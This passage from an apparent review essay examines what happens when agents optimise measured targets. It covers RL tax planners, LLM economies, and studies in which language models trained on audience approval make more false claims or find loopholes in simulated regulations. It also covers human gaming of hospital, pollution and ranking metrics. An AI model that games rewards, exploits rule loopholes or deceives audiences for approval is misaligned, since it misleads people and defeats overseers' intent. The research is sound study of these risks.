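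The result therefore concerns how agents learn as much as what they value. Among agents trained with different degrees of concern for others, those that gave the others' log returns 70% of the weight of their own collected the most apples. Those that weighted everyone equally collected the fewest and had the least equal outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that newer learning methods might help the groups trained on total reward, and that apples grew back too readily to create much scarcity. The objective also requires positive returns, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so games with heavy fines would need a different version.

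Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, change how agents learn from their rewards but leave the rewards themselves unchanged. Each agent calculates which change in its policy would raise its own return and which would raise the group's average. If the two conflict, it uses the change that raises whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. Under the assumptions of their proof, a small enough update never lowers either return. B's decision to cut back would lower both, so this rule wouldn't produce it. The proof covers one agent's update, but in practice the other agents are changing at the same time.

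Kim and Sycara also warn that too much focus on fairness can hinder learning in tasks that require cooperation. They measure fairness by what agents earn from the game, excluding gifts. Otherwise, a cleaner that collects no apples but is given them by other agents would appear to have an equal share.

### Equal earnings and equal work

A July 2026 study of combined altruism and fairness measured how agents shared both the work and the reward. As mentioned earlier, it gives the range of equality as 0 to 1. That is correct for its own formula, which divides by $2(N-1)$, but Perolat and colleagues divide by $2N$, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those elsewhere.

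The study adds two metrics for Cleanup. Contribution is the number of cleaning actions per step across the group. The mutual metric applies the equality formula to those actions, so it is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning and 1 when everyone does the same amount.

Each pair of agents was trained with one of four rewards: each agent's own reward, the pair's average reward, inequity aversion, or a mixture of altruism and fairness. The Cleanup figures are averages over ten runs.

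| Reward used in training | Cleanup: reward per step | Equality | Contribution | Mutual metric | Harvest: reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pair's average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

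In Cleanup, agents trained on the pair's average reward cleaned almost as much as agents trained on a mixed reward for altruism and fairness, but one agent in the pair did all the cleaning. The pair earned 0.64 points per cleaning action, compared with 1.03 for agents trained on the mixed reward. In the harder of two settings, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with the mixed reward and in two of ten with inequity aversion.

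Inequity aversion also shows why it helps to measure work separately. Its equality was fairly high, at 0.60, but its mutual metric was only 0.22. According to the researchers, the free-rider mainly left some apples for the cleaner and did little extra cleaning itself. That narrowed the gap in earnings, which the reward measured, but did little to clean the river.

In Harvest, every method produced high equality, but only agents with the mixed reward kept collecting apples at a steady pace. The other three pairs had left hardly any apples by the end. The selfish pair had the highest equality, 0.99, but collected about a third less than the best pair. Two agents that deplete the apples at the same rate end up equal, so the selfish pair would look the most successful to someone who saw only the equality scores. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so the exact ranking is uncertain,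 but the drop in rewards during the episode clearly shows that the apple supply collapsed.

The researchers then varied the strength of each motive. In Cleanup, a stronger preference for fairness spread the earnings and the cleaning more evenly without noticeably changing how much the pair cleaned. In Harvest with five agents, the fairness preference made little difference until it was set to an extreme value, which only partly prevented the collapse. Stronger altruism did prevent the collapse when Harvest was played in pairs. In Cleanup, however, when agents were so altruistic that they gave almost no weight to their own reward, both equality and the sharing of work fell sharply.

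## Simulated economies and markets run on a measured target

In the simulated commons, the agents that picked the apples also had the fairness motive. Tax policy usually splits these roles between workers, who look after themselves, and a government, which tries to improve a figure for the whole population. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy with this split in *The AI Economist* and trained both the workers and the government by reinforcement learning.

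### Workers who earn and a planner who taxes

Four workers move around a grid, gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker gains utility from coins, with diminishing returns, and loses utility from effort. The low-skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them to the most skilled worker, who built most of the houses.

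A separate neural network, the planner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. Each game lasts 1,000 steps and has ten tax periods. At the end of each period, the workers pay tax on that period's earnings, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares.

In the inner loop of training, workers learn what pays best under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner learns which taxes give the best result for the group once workers have responded. Because the workers and the planner learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Workers can also learn from high random taxes early in training that work is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%.

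Only the planner pursued a social metric. The workers saw the nearby map, their own situation, the market and the tax rates. In *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the work, they also saw the previous year's incomes without names, but no welfare score. The economy therefore tests the effect of rewarding a planner for a metric, and can't show how workers would react to seeing it.

### What equality times productivity rewards

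The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity:

$$\text{score} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has after tax and redistribution, and $G$ is the Gini coefficient of those amounts. The factor $N/(N-1)$ makes equality range from 0 to 1 for any group size. Productivity is the total number of coins.

The table shows what this score trades off in four invented outcomes.

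| Outcome | Coins of the four workers | Productivity | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100, 200, 300, 1,000 | 1,600 | 0.42 | 667 |
| Moderate tax | 200, 250, 300, 650 | 1,400 | 0.67 | 933 |
| Full redistribution | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 800 | 1.00 | 800 |
| Richest worker loses half | 100, 200, 300, 500 | 1,100 | 0.61 | 667 |

The moderate tax scores highest because the gain in equality outweighs the loss of 200 coins. Full redistribution makes everyone equal but, in this example, halves production.

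In the last row, the richest worker loses 500 coins, nobody else gains any, and the score stays the same. The reason becomes clear if we multiply the formula out for four workers, ranked from the poorest ($x_1$) to the richest ($x_4$):

$$\text{score} = 2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0\,x_4$$

The score counts a coin at twice its value if the poorest worker holds it and at zero if the richest does. It is therefore safer than equality alone, which rises when the richest worker loses coins, even if no one else gains them. But it still gives the planner no reason to prevent such a loss unless some of those coins would have reached other workers through taxes or trade.

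The score also leaves out how hard workers have to work, which matters to them. A planner with this objective takes effort into account only for the coins it produces.

### The gain over other taxes

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, with 2018 US federal rates, and with rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula derives each tax rate from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, or how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes.

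In the 2020 experiments, the planner scored 16% higher than the Saez taxes, which came second. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%, so the product of the two was roughly 30% higher. A journal article with the same main title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reported a smaller lead over Saez of just over 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

Part of this lead may come from the choice of target, since the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times productivity. When the researchers trained the planner to maximise an average of utilities with more weight on low earners, its lead fell to about 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner and the formula produced nearly the same taxes.

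The rest of the lead probably comes from interactions between workers, which the formula leaves out. When the planner raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and prices fell. The two least skilled workers then earned less, though neither earned enough to pay that rate. A planner trained on outcomes can adjust for this effect without a model of its cause.

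The choice of target mattered more in the larger economy. The planner settled on similar taxes under either target with four workers in the main map, but with ten workers the taxes differed and were lower overall when the target was equality times productivity. An adviser using this method would therefore have to justify the target as well as the taxes.

### How workers lowered their tax bills

The workers found that they could pay less tax by controlling how much they earned in each period. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in each period and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 coins in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 50 on the same total income.

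High earners in the simulation learned to alternate between high and low incomes. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than evasion, because the workers couldn't hide any income. It appeared under both the Saez taxes and the planner's taxes, which charged lower rates on some high incomes than on lower ones. It didn't appear under the US rates, which rise with income and so tax uneven earnings more than steady ones.

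The planner's reported lead already includes the effects of this gaming, since the workers adapted throughout training. The workers were exploiting income per tax period, because their tax bills depended on it. They were not over-optimising the social metric, which they never saw.

#### A trial with people

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the planner's tax schedules on people recruited online, who played in groups of four for real money. On equality times productivity, the schedule did about as well as the Saez taxes and the US rates, and significantly better than no taxes. On a measure that gave more weight to poorer players, it scored higher than all three.

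The schedule had never been trained on people, so this result is some evidence that the planner hadn't merely exploited quirks of the simulated workers. But the researchers removed trading from the game and lowered the income brackets to a third of their original levels to suit people's slower play. They also chose the schedule from several that had done well in simulation. People blocked one another from the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had learned not to do.

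Players saw the tax schedule and how many more houses would be worth building in the current period. Neither is a social metric, and the list of on-screen information includes no equality or welfare score.

### A language model as the planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the workers and the planner with language models. In the main experiments, all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Up to 100 workers, with invented biographies based on US census data, chose how many hours to work. The planner adjusted the tax rates once per simulated year.

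The planner learned without any change to the model's weights. Its prompt contained recent welfare scores, the distribution of incomes and utilities, the best taxes found so far and their score, and an instruction to maximise the welfare score. Welfare was therefore a target that the model read in its prompt.

Social welfare in this economy was the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income before tax:

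$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

Dividing each worker's utility by their income $z_i$ gives more weight to low earners, but it also means the planner could over-optimise the score by making workers worse off. A worker with a utility of 10 and an income of 100 adds 0.10 to the score. If taxes push the worker to cut their hours, so that income falls to 50 and utility to 8, the worker adds 0.16. Karten and colleagues report that the total amount of work held up under the planner's taxes, so the planner doesn't seem to have raised the score this way on a large scale.

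In the setting with seven tax brackets, welfare was 93% higher under the planner's taxes than under the US rates. However, the workers' utility included a penalty for being dissatisfied with their taxes. In a separate step, the language model judged whether each worker was satisfied, given their biography. A mismatch of one tax bracket halved a worker's utility, so removing the penalty for everyone could nearly double welfare without anyone earning more. For the one worker whose path the researchers plot, the final taxes removed almost the whole penalty.

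In the reported results, taxes based on the Saez approach improved welfare more than the planner did, although the abstract states that the planner did better. The Saez taxes raised welfare by 114% over the US rates, and they also outperformed the planner in a simpler setting with three brackets. The comparison favours Saez somewhat, because the researchers found those taxes by starting from the planner's solution and looking for improvements.

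Besides a record of its scores, the planner also needed instructions on how to choose taxes. It reached 84.9% of the best achievable welfare when the prompt told it to try varied taxes and to settle on those that worked, but only 63.0% without the instruction to settle. Larger models did better. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o reached 98.2% of the maximum and Llama reached 90.0%.

It isn't entirely clear whether the workers saw the welfare score. Their listed observations include their incomes before and after tax, tax rate, share of the revenue and history, but not welfare. The program outline, however, passes the welfare score to the step that updates each worker. Karten and colleagues didn't compare workers who saw the score with workers who didn't, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing it would affect them.

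In another version, workers elected a planner each year to set taxes. Candidates wrote platforms to win votes, which a platform can do without improving welfare. One candidate planned to keep more of its own earnings while "sounding fair to the median voter". In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third got about 25% less utility. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or drifted depending on who won.

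### Training on an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from such approval. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They gave the models the real product description, biography or article for each task and told them to stay truthful.

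For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

A trained model competed with its untrained version for the audience's choice, and its win rate was the measure of success. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the time. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for text feedback.

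| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both models produced more of each. Across all their checks and both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's false claims on social media, which fell under both methods.

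Most of these increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. For example, Qwen's false claims on social media nearly tripled, but over 95% of its posts still passed the check. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

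It is less clear whether the false claims won the audience over. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, yet its misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the training method. Llama gained much more in sales with a smaller rise in misrepresentation. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten cases, but each correlation rests on only three models, one untrained and two trained. The models may have learned a more vivid style that pleased the audience and also happened to produce more errors.

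Either way, the experiment shows how a rewarded metric can omit something important. The audience saw the messages but couldn't check them against the facts, so a false claim could go unpenalized. The trained model also scored higher with real people. When they compared Llama's sales pitches, they chose the trained model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

This kind of competition is also structured like a social dilemma. A seller who trains a model on approval gains customers at a rival's expense, but the advantage disappears if the rival does the same. When El and Zou's two trained versions competed in sales, each won about half the time, so the sellers end up about where they started. Both versions also made more false claims than the untrained model, which leaves buyers worse informed.

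### Training under simulated regulations

Real organisations also work under rules that might limit the damage. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model rewarded for a measured outcome will look for gaps in those rules. The researchers built 72 simulated settings from areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, and removed the corrections. Another 20 contained invented loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented loopholes into fictional worlds.

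The model, Qwen3 30B, read the rules and how outcomes would be scored, then wrote a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what the plan would achieve and scored it, and that score was the training reward. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the software added a rule to close it, and training continued.

In the settings based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, and about 91% of its strategies matched a loophole that authorities had closed. The strategies complied with the rules as written while defeating their purpose.

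Some of this could be memory, because the model's training data may have described the real loopholes. The invented settings help check this, because nobody could have written about their loopholes before. In those settings, about a third of the trained model's distinct strategies matched none of the loopholes the researchers had planted. These strategies could be new loopholes or plans that wouldn't work. A language model rated the strategies only moderately feasible, at 2.2 out of 4 in the invented settings and 1.9 in the fictional ones.

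The design also pushed the model towards loopholes, because it rewarded the model more for beating the best score so far while new rules kept closing off the methods it had used. Liu and colleagues found that current safeguards gave limited protection. Models tended to refuse openly harmful requests but rarely objected when the task was only to achieve a high score. New rules often closed a shallow version of a loophole without fixing its cause, and the model then found subtler ones.

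The researchers point out that regulators could use such a system to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Likewise, adding rules around a social metric doesn't necessarily protect what the metric is meant to measure if the pressure to raise it continues.

### Scores fed back without training

El and Zou changed their models' weights to fit the audience's approval. An agent that only reads a published number keeps the same weights, so these results apply to reported metrics only if feedback in a prompt can have a similar effect.

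Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) argued in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that feedback from its earlier outputs can lead a language model to pursue a target in harmful ways. In one of their examples, a model writes Twitter posts to attract engagement. It sees its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity, although the model's weights don't change. They also described a second route, in which an agent changes its whole approach after running into an obstacle and causes harm that its instructions never mentioned.

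Liu and colleagues' comparisons without training support part of this argument. The same model, with its weights fixed, wrote as many plans as the trained version had. When it wrote them all independently, it found 54% of the known loopholes in the real regulations, close to the 61% it found with training. When it worked in rounds and saw the new rules after each round, it found 43%.

A model can therefore find most of these loopholes without training, but its success doesn't seem to come from the feedback between rounds. Making more attempts under the original rules uncovered more loopholes than revising in response to new rules. Training made a much bigger difference to how far the model pushed a score. In one setting about social media engagement, the trained model's best score was about 25 times that of the untrained model working in rounds.

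The planner in Karten and colleagues' economy also read its past scores and raised them without training, but in this case welfare, as they defined it, improved. Its score covered most of what the researchers wanted, whereas engagement leaves out toxicity. Reading a score at run time seems to help or harm for much the same reasons as training on it, though less strongly.

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to raise the score it read, or something close to it. Gallego's models had no such instructions for equality, sustainability or peace, and he found no sign of over-optimisation. The instructions might explain the difference, but so might the lack of an audience to please in his task.

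An experiment could separate these explanations by asking copies of a model to summarise news accurately over many rounds. Some copies would see how much engagement each post had received, others would see the same figures with an instruction to raise them, and the rest would see none. If false claims rose only among the copies told to raise engagement, showing the figures alone would be fairly harmless. If false claims also rose among the copies that only saw the figures, the model would have inferred, without being told, that it should raise engagement.

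## Household comparisons and official rankings

Governments and companies often publish figures about how people or organisations behave, and the consequences of a bad figure vary widely. A household loses nothing when a letter shows that it uses more electricity than its neighbours, but a hospital manager may lose her job when too many patients wait too long. Households that receive these comparisons usually cut their use a little. Managers and officials have responded to high-stakes figures with some larger improvements, but they have also neglected whatever the figures leave out and reported false numbers.

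### Why saving electricity or water is a social dilemma

Suppose a household values its last kilowatt-hour of the day at 12 cents and pays 11 cents for it, the cost of producing it. Generating it also causes 5 cents of pollution damage, spread over millions of people. Using it leaves the household 1 cent better off, but everyone together, including the household, 4 cents worse off.

Water from a shared source is a common-pool resource because every household's use leaves less for the others. Ferraro and Price (2011) make this point in *Using Non-Pecuniary Strategies to Influence Behavior* about Cobb County, Georgia, where drought had repeatedly affected the rivers and lakes that supply its water.

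Unlike a player who contributes in a public goods game, a household that cuts its consumption also lowers its own bill. A comparison with the neighbours might therefore encourage it to do its share, or just show it that it is wasting money.

### The average as a magnet

In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) tested such comparisons on 290 households in San Marcos, California. They read the electricity meters and left two messages on each door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's recent daily use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. For a randomly chosen half of the households, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average and a sad face if it had used more.

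The table gives the change in daily use from the baseline, in kilowatt-hours. Households used about 15 a day on average.

| Use before the messages | Message | First week | Next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Below average | Average only | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | +0.24 | +0.10 |

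Schultz and colleagues describe the average as a magnet. People treat it as the normal amount to use, so a household that learns it is below average may feel free to use more. The happy face shows the household that others approve of its low use, which removes this reason to use more.

If comparison with the average raises some households' electricity use as much as it lowers others', it saves nothing overall, just as imitation alone couldn't lower contributions in Ilami and Heydari's model. In the first week, the increases and decreases nearly cancelled among households that saw only the average, leaving a saving of about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per household. Households that also saw the faces saved about 0.6 kilowatt-hours each.

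However, every household in the experiment received a message, so some of the movement towards the average might have happened without one. For example, a family that was away during the baseline fortnight would have counted as a low user, and its use would have risen when it came home. Similarly, a family that counted as a high user because it had guests would have used less after they left.

The comparison between households with and without the happy face avoids this problem, because the face was assigned at random. In the first week, electricity use rose by 0.65 kilowatt-hours less in households with the face, but the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.9 either way. Over the next three weeks the difference was 0.88, just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that approval limits increases among low users,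 but weaker evidence that the average alone makes them use more.

### Water letters in Georgia

Ferraro and Price's study had an untreated group and far more households. In May 2007, the Cobb County water utility randomly assigned about 107,000 households to four groups. About 72,000 households got nothing, and the other three groups had about 11,700 each. One group received a sheet of water-saving tips, another received the tips and a letter asking everyone to help conserve water, and the last received both, plus a comparison of the household's water use with its neighbours'. A household might learn that it had used 52,000 gallons the previous summer, that the median household had used 35,000, and that it had used more water than 73% of its neighbours.

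Tips alone reduced summer water use by about 1%. Combining tips with an appeal and a household comparison reduced it by 4.8%, or 1,740 gallons per household. The utility achieved these reductions with a single letter and a follow-up tip sheet.

Households that had used less than the median also cut their use, by 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for those above it. The magnet effect would have raised use among the low users. But the letter also asked everybody to save, and low users responded to the letter about as much with the comparison as without it. The request to save may have outweighed the magnet effect, or there may have been no magnet effect. The experiment also left out the households that used least, which had the most room to increase their use.

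The effect faded from 5.6% in June to 3.6% in September, almost entirely because high users returned towards their old habits. Some low users phoned the utility to complain that it was spending money on them instead of on heavier users.

### Home energy reports

The San Marcos experiment inspired the company Opower, which mailed energy reports to households on behalf of their utilities. By 2012, 6.2 million US households were getting them, according to *Opower*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Each report compared the household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours with similar-sized homes and the same type of heating, and gave advice on saving energy.

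*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials covering 600,000 households, some of which received reports while the rest served as controls. The reports reduced electricity use by 2.0% on average, about as much as a short-term price rise of 11% to 20% would. The tenth of households that had used the most saved 6.3%, while the tenth that had used the least still saved 0.3% on average.

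The reports also rated households' efficiency, similar to the happy face. Allcott compared households just above and below the rating cut-offs and found that the rating had no significant effect on low users. This casts doubt on the idea that approval kept them from using more, though households on both sides of a cut-off still received tips and a general message that saving is good.

In Italy, by contrast, a better rating did reduce energy use. An energy company there emailed customers a comparison with one, two or three thumbs up. A third thumb lowered use among efficient households by a little under 1%, while a second had no clear effect. Households that earned the third thumb were already well below average, so the average encouraged them to use more while the approval encouraged them to use less. The programme as a whole saved only about 0.35% in its first year.

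#### How long the savings last

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three utilities for four to five years. At one utility, daily meter readings show that electricity use dropped within days of a report's arrival, by about as much as switching off three 60-watt bulbs for an hour, and then gradually rose again. These cycles almost disappeared after the first four reports, but the underlying saving kept growing, reaching about 3% by the second year.

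After about two years, the utilities stopped sending reports to a randomly chosen part of the group. The savings in those homes shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Savings were 50% to 60% larger in homes that kept getting reports than in homes that stopped getting them.

Two years of reports should have been enough for households to learn how they compared with others, so the continuing effect of further reports suggests that they also work as reminders. Allcott and Rogers propose that repeated reminders gradually build habits, such as turning off lights, and influence which appliances people buy. Large purchases explain only a small part of the saving. At one utility, 48 in every 1,000 households with reports joined a programme for efficient appliances or home improvements, compared with 44 without.

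#### Why the early results were too high

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten Opower trials to predict energy savings in the 101 that followed. The trials covered 8.6 million households in all. The predictions were substantially too high, even though every trial was randomised and Allcott had detailed data on the households. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the reports first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities had also started with their heaviest users and added the others later.

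Political identity may matter for the same reason. In a 2018 retrospective on their experiment, Schultz and colleagues cite Costa and Kahn's analysis of Opower data, in which one group of households used more electricity after receiving reports. These were conservative households with above-average use that neither donated to environmental groups nor paid for renewable energy.

Reviews of many experiments also find smaller effects in larger or better-controlled studies. *Information Strategies and Energy Conservation Behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) found an average energy saving of 7.4% across experiments from 1975 to 2012, but only about 2% in those with the strongest controls. *Field Interventions for Climate Change Mitigation Behaviors* (Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) combined ten earlier reviews covering 430 studies of many kinds of environmental behaviour. After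 correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, it estimated an average improvement of 7 percentage points, which fell to about 2 points in studies with more than 9,000 participants. Social comparisons and financial incentives were still the most effective interventions.

Energy savings are also an incomplete measure of welfare, because a family that turns down the heating saves money but has a colder house, and some people dislike being compared. Allcott and Kessler, in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, found that home energy reports raised welfare in their sample, but that the usual way of evaluating them overstates the gain by a factor of 3.7.

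#### Households that don't pay the bill

Researchers have tested whether comparisons work as social pressure or as advice about money by sending them to people who don't pay for what they use. Myers and Souza, in *Social comparison nudges without monetary incentives*, sent energy reports to tenants of a college residence who paid no energy bills. The reports had almost no effect, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a thermostat change of more than 0.36 degrees Fahrenheit. Cherry, McEvoy and Mohr, in *Promoting Energy Conservation*, also found that comparisons were less effective for residents whose rent included electricity.

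In West, Fairlie and colleagues' *Do Pecuniary Incentives Crowd Out Social Pressure?* (2018), water customers responded equally to comparisons whether their financial incentive to save was weak or strong. These results are compatible if comparisons work only when people gain something by saving, but the size of the gain hardly matters. Students in a residence may also differ from other households in ways unrelated to the bill, since most will soon move out.

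If the reports work only when people also save money, they are weaker evidence about social dilemmas than they first appear, because they may mainly help people do what was already in their interest.

### Air-quality readings in Chinese cities

Chinese city leaders have much more at stake in a published number, because their superiors consider environmental targets when deciding whom to promote. For years, a prominent measure was the number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed at or below 100. City governments ran the monitoring stations and reported the readings themselves.

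If officials were reporting honestly, days with readings just below 100 should be about as common as days with readings just above it. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, examined the figures that cities reported from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break at the cut-off in about half of the cities. Officials there seem to have reported readings slightly above 100 as slightly below it.

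From 2012, China's central government introduced automatic pollution monitoring stations that send their data straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each switch to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching rise, so the air hadn't suddenly become dirtier.

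The jump alone doesn't prove that officials had lied, because manual equipment can also be inaccurate. The break at the blue-sky cut-off is better evidence of deliberate falsification, since faulty equipment would be about as likely to read 99 as 101. Whatever the cause, residents had been acting on bad information. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests people took more care once they knew how bad the air was.

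#### Cleaner air after honest readings

The jump also makes the official record misleading about progress. Suppose a city reports a pollution level of 100 when the true level is 135, then installs automatic monitors and cuts pollution by a fifth. The true level falls to 108, but the official figure rises from 100 to 108. A leader whose promotion depends on that figure would have good reason to delay the new monitors.

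Fine-particle pollution across China fell by around 40% between 2013 and 2021, according to satellite-based estimates from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index. Many other policies, including limits on coal, contributed to the decline, so monitoring accounts for only part of it. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) isolated part of monitoring's effect by using the rules that determined how many monitors each city received. More monitoring led officials to take more action against polluting firms and reduced pollution overall. The effect came from officials with promotions at stake and was stronger where the data were harder to manipulate.

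Officials could still cheat after air monitoring was automated, but at a different point in the process. In 2016, local environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the air inlets of monitoring stations, so the instruments measured filtered air and accurately transmitted those readings. A court later sent several of the officials to prison.

Officials can also clean the air only near a monitor, for instance by spraying the surrounding streets with water. The reading is then accurate, and nearby residents may breathe slightly better air, but it no longer represents air quality across the city.

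### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals faced targets that put managers' jobs at risk. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from zero to three stars, with heavy weight on waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that six of the twelve trusts that received no stars in the first year soon had new chief executives.

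Bevan and Hood cite figures showing that the share of patients who stayed in accident and emergency departments for longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by early 2004. Very long waits for planned operations also became much rarer.

Some trusts met their targets by neglecting patients whom the targets didn't cover. An eye hospital in Bristol shortened waits for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost vision as a result over two years. Elsewhere, patients waited in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the time was measured from when they entered. Some departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week in which inspectors measured performance, so the waiting times for that week were accurate but unrepresentative.

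Other trusts altered the records. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and staff at about a third of the services "corrected" response times to just under eight minutes. Government auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

These cases show that gaming happened, but not how much of the improvement it accounts for. Patient surveys offer one check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they had less reason than the hospitals to understate it. Bevan and Hood criticise the government for not setting up a systematic audit that could have settled the question.

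### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked up to 190 economies by how easily a firm could do things such as start a company, get a construction permit and pay taxes. Politicians campaigned on the rankings and investors watched them, although no government's funding depended directly on its rank.

In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that governments responded to the World Bank's public Ease of Doing Business ranking by choosing legal reforms that would improve their position. They used data on reforms, a survey of professional investors and a study of India. A better rank made investors view a country more favourably, which gave governments a reason to seek one. India's government set a public goal of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

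The index mostly measured rules for a standard firm in a country's largest city, or in the two largest cities for a few big countries, such as Mumbai and Delhi in India. A government could therefore raise its ranking by improving procedures only in those cities, even if firms elsewhere saw no change.

Even in the cities measured, official procedures could differ widely from what firms experienced. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the time legal procedures were supposed to take with the time firms said they took. The two barely matched, because officials in many countries enforced strict rules for some firms and waived them for others. Shortening the official procedure might therefore raise a country's rank without helping a firm that had never followed it. Changes in the Bank's method also moved countries up and down, so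 a higher rank didn't always mean that a government had made reforms.

The false reporting that ended the index came from its publisher, the World Bank. The bank stopped publication in 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and an internal review found improper changes to the data for four countries. Correcting the data lowered China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, the corrections lowered Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd, raised Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th, and left the United Arab Emirates at 16th.

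An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in September 2021 that pressure from the World Bank's senior leaders had led staff to change China's figures in the Doing Business index while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Some of those leaders disputed the findings. The Bank discontinued the index that month. Most countries' data showed no such irregularities, but users could not tell which figures to trust.

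### Whether targets help on balance

Evidence of gaming isn't enough to show that a target did more harm than good. Researchers also need data on outcomes that the target didn't cover, and a comparison with places that had no such target.

Scotland provides a comparison for English hospitals, since it had a similar health service but no star ratings. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) found that targets reduced waiting times in England relative to Scotland. They found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care, or that patients left hospital in worse health.

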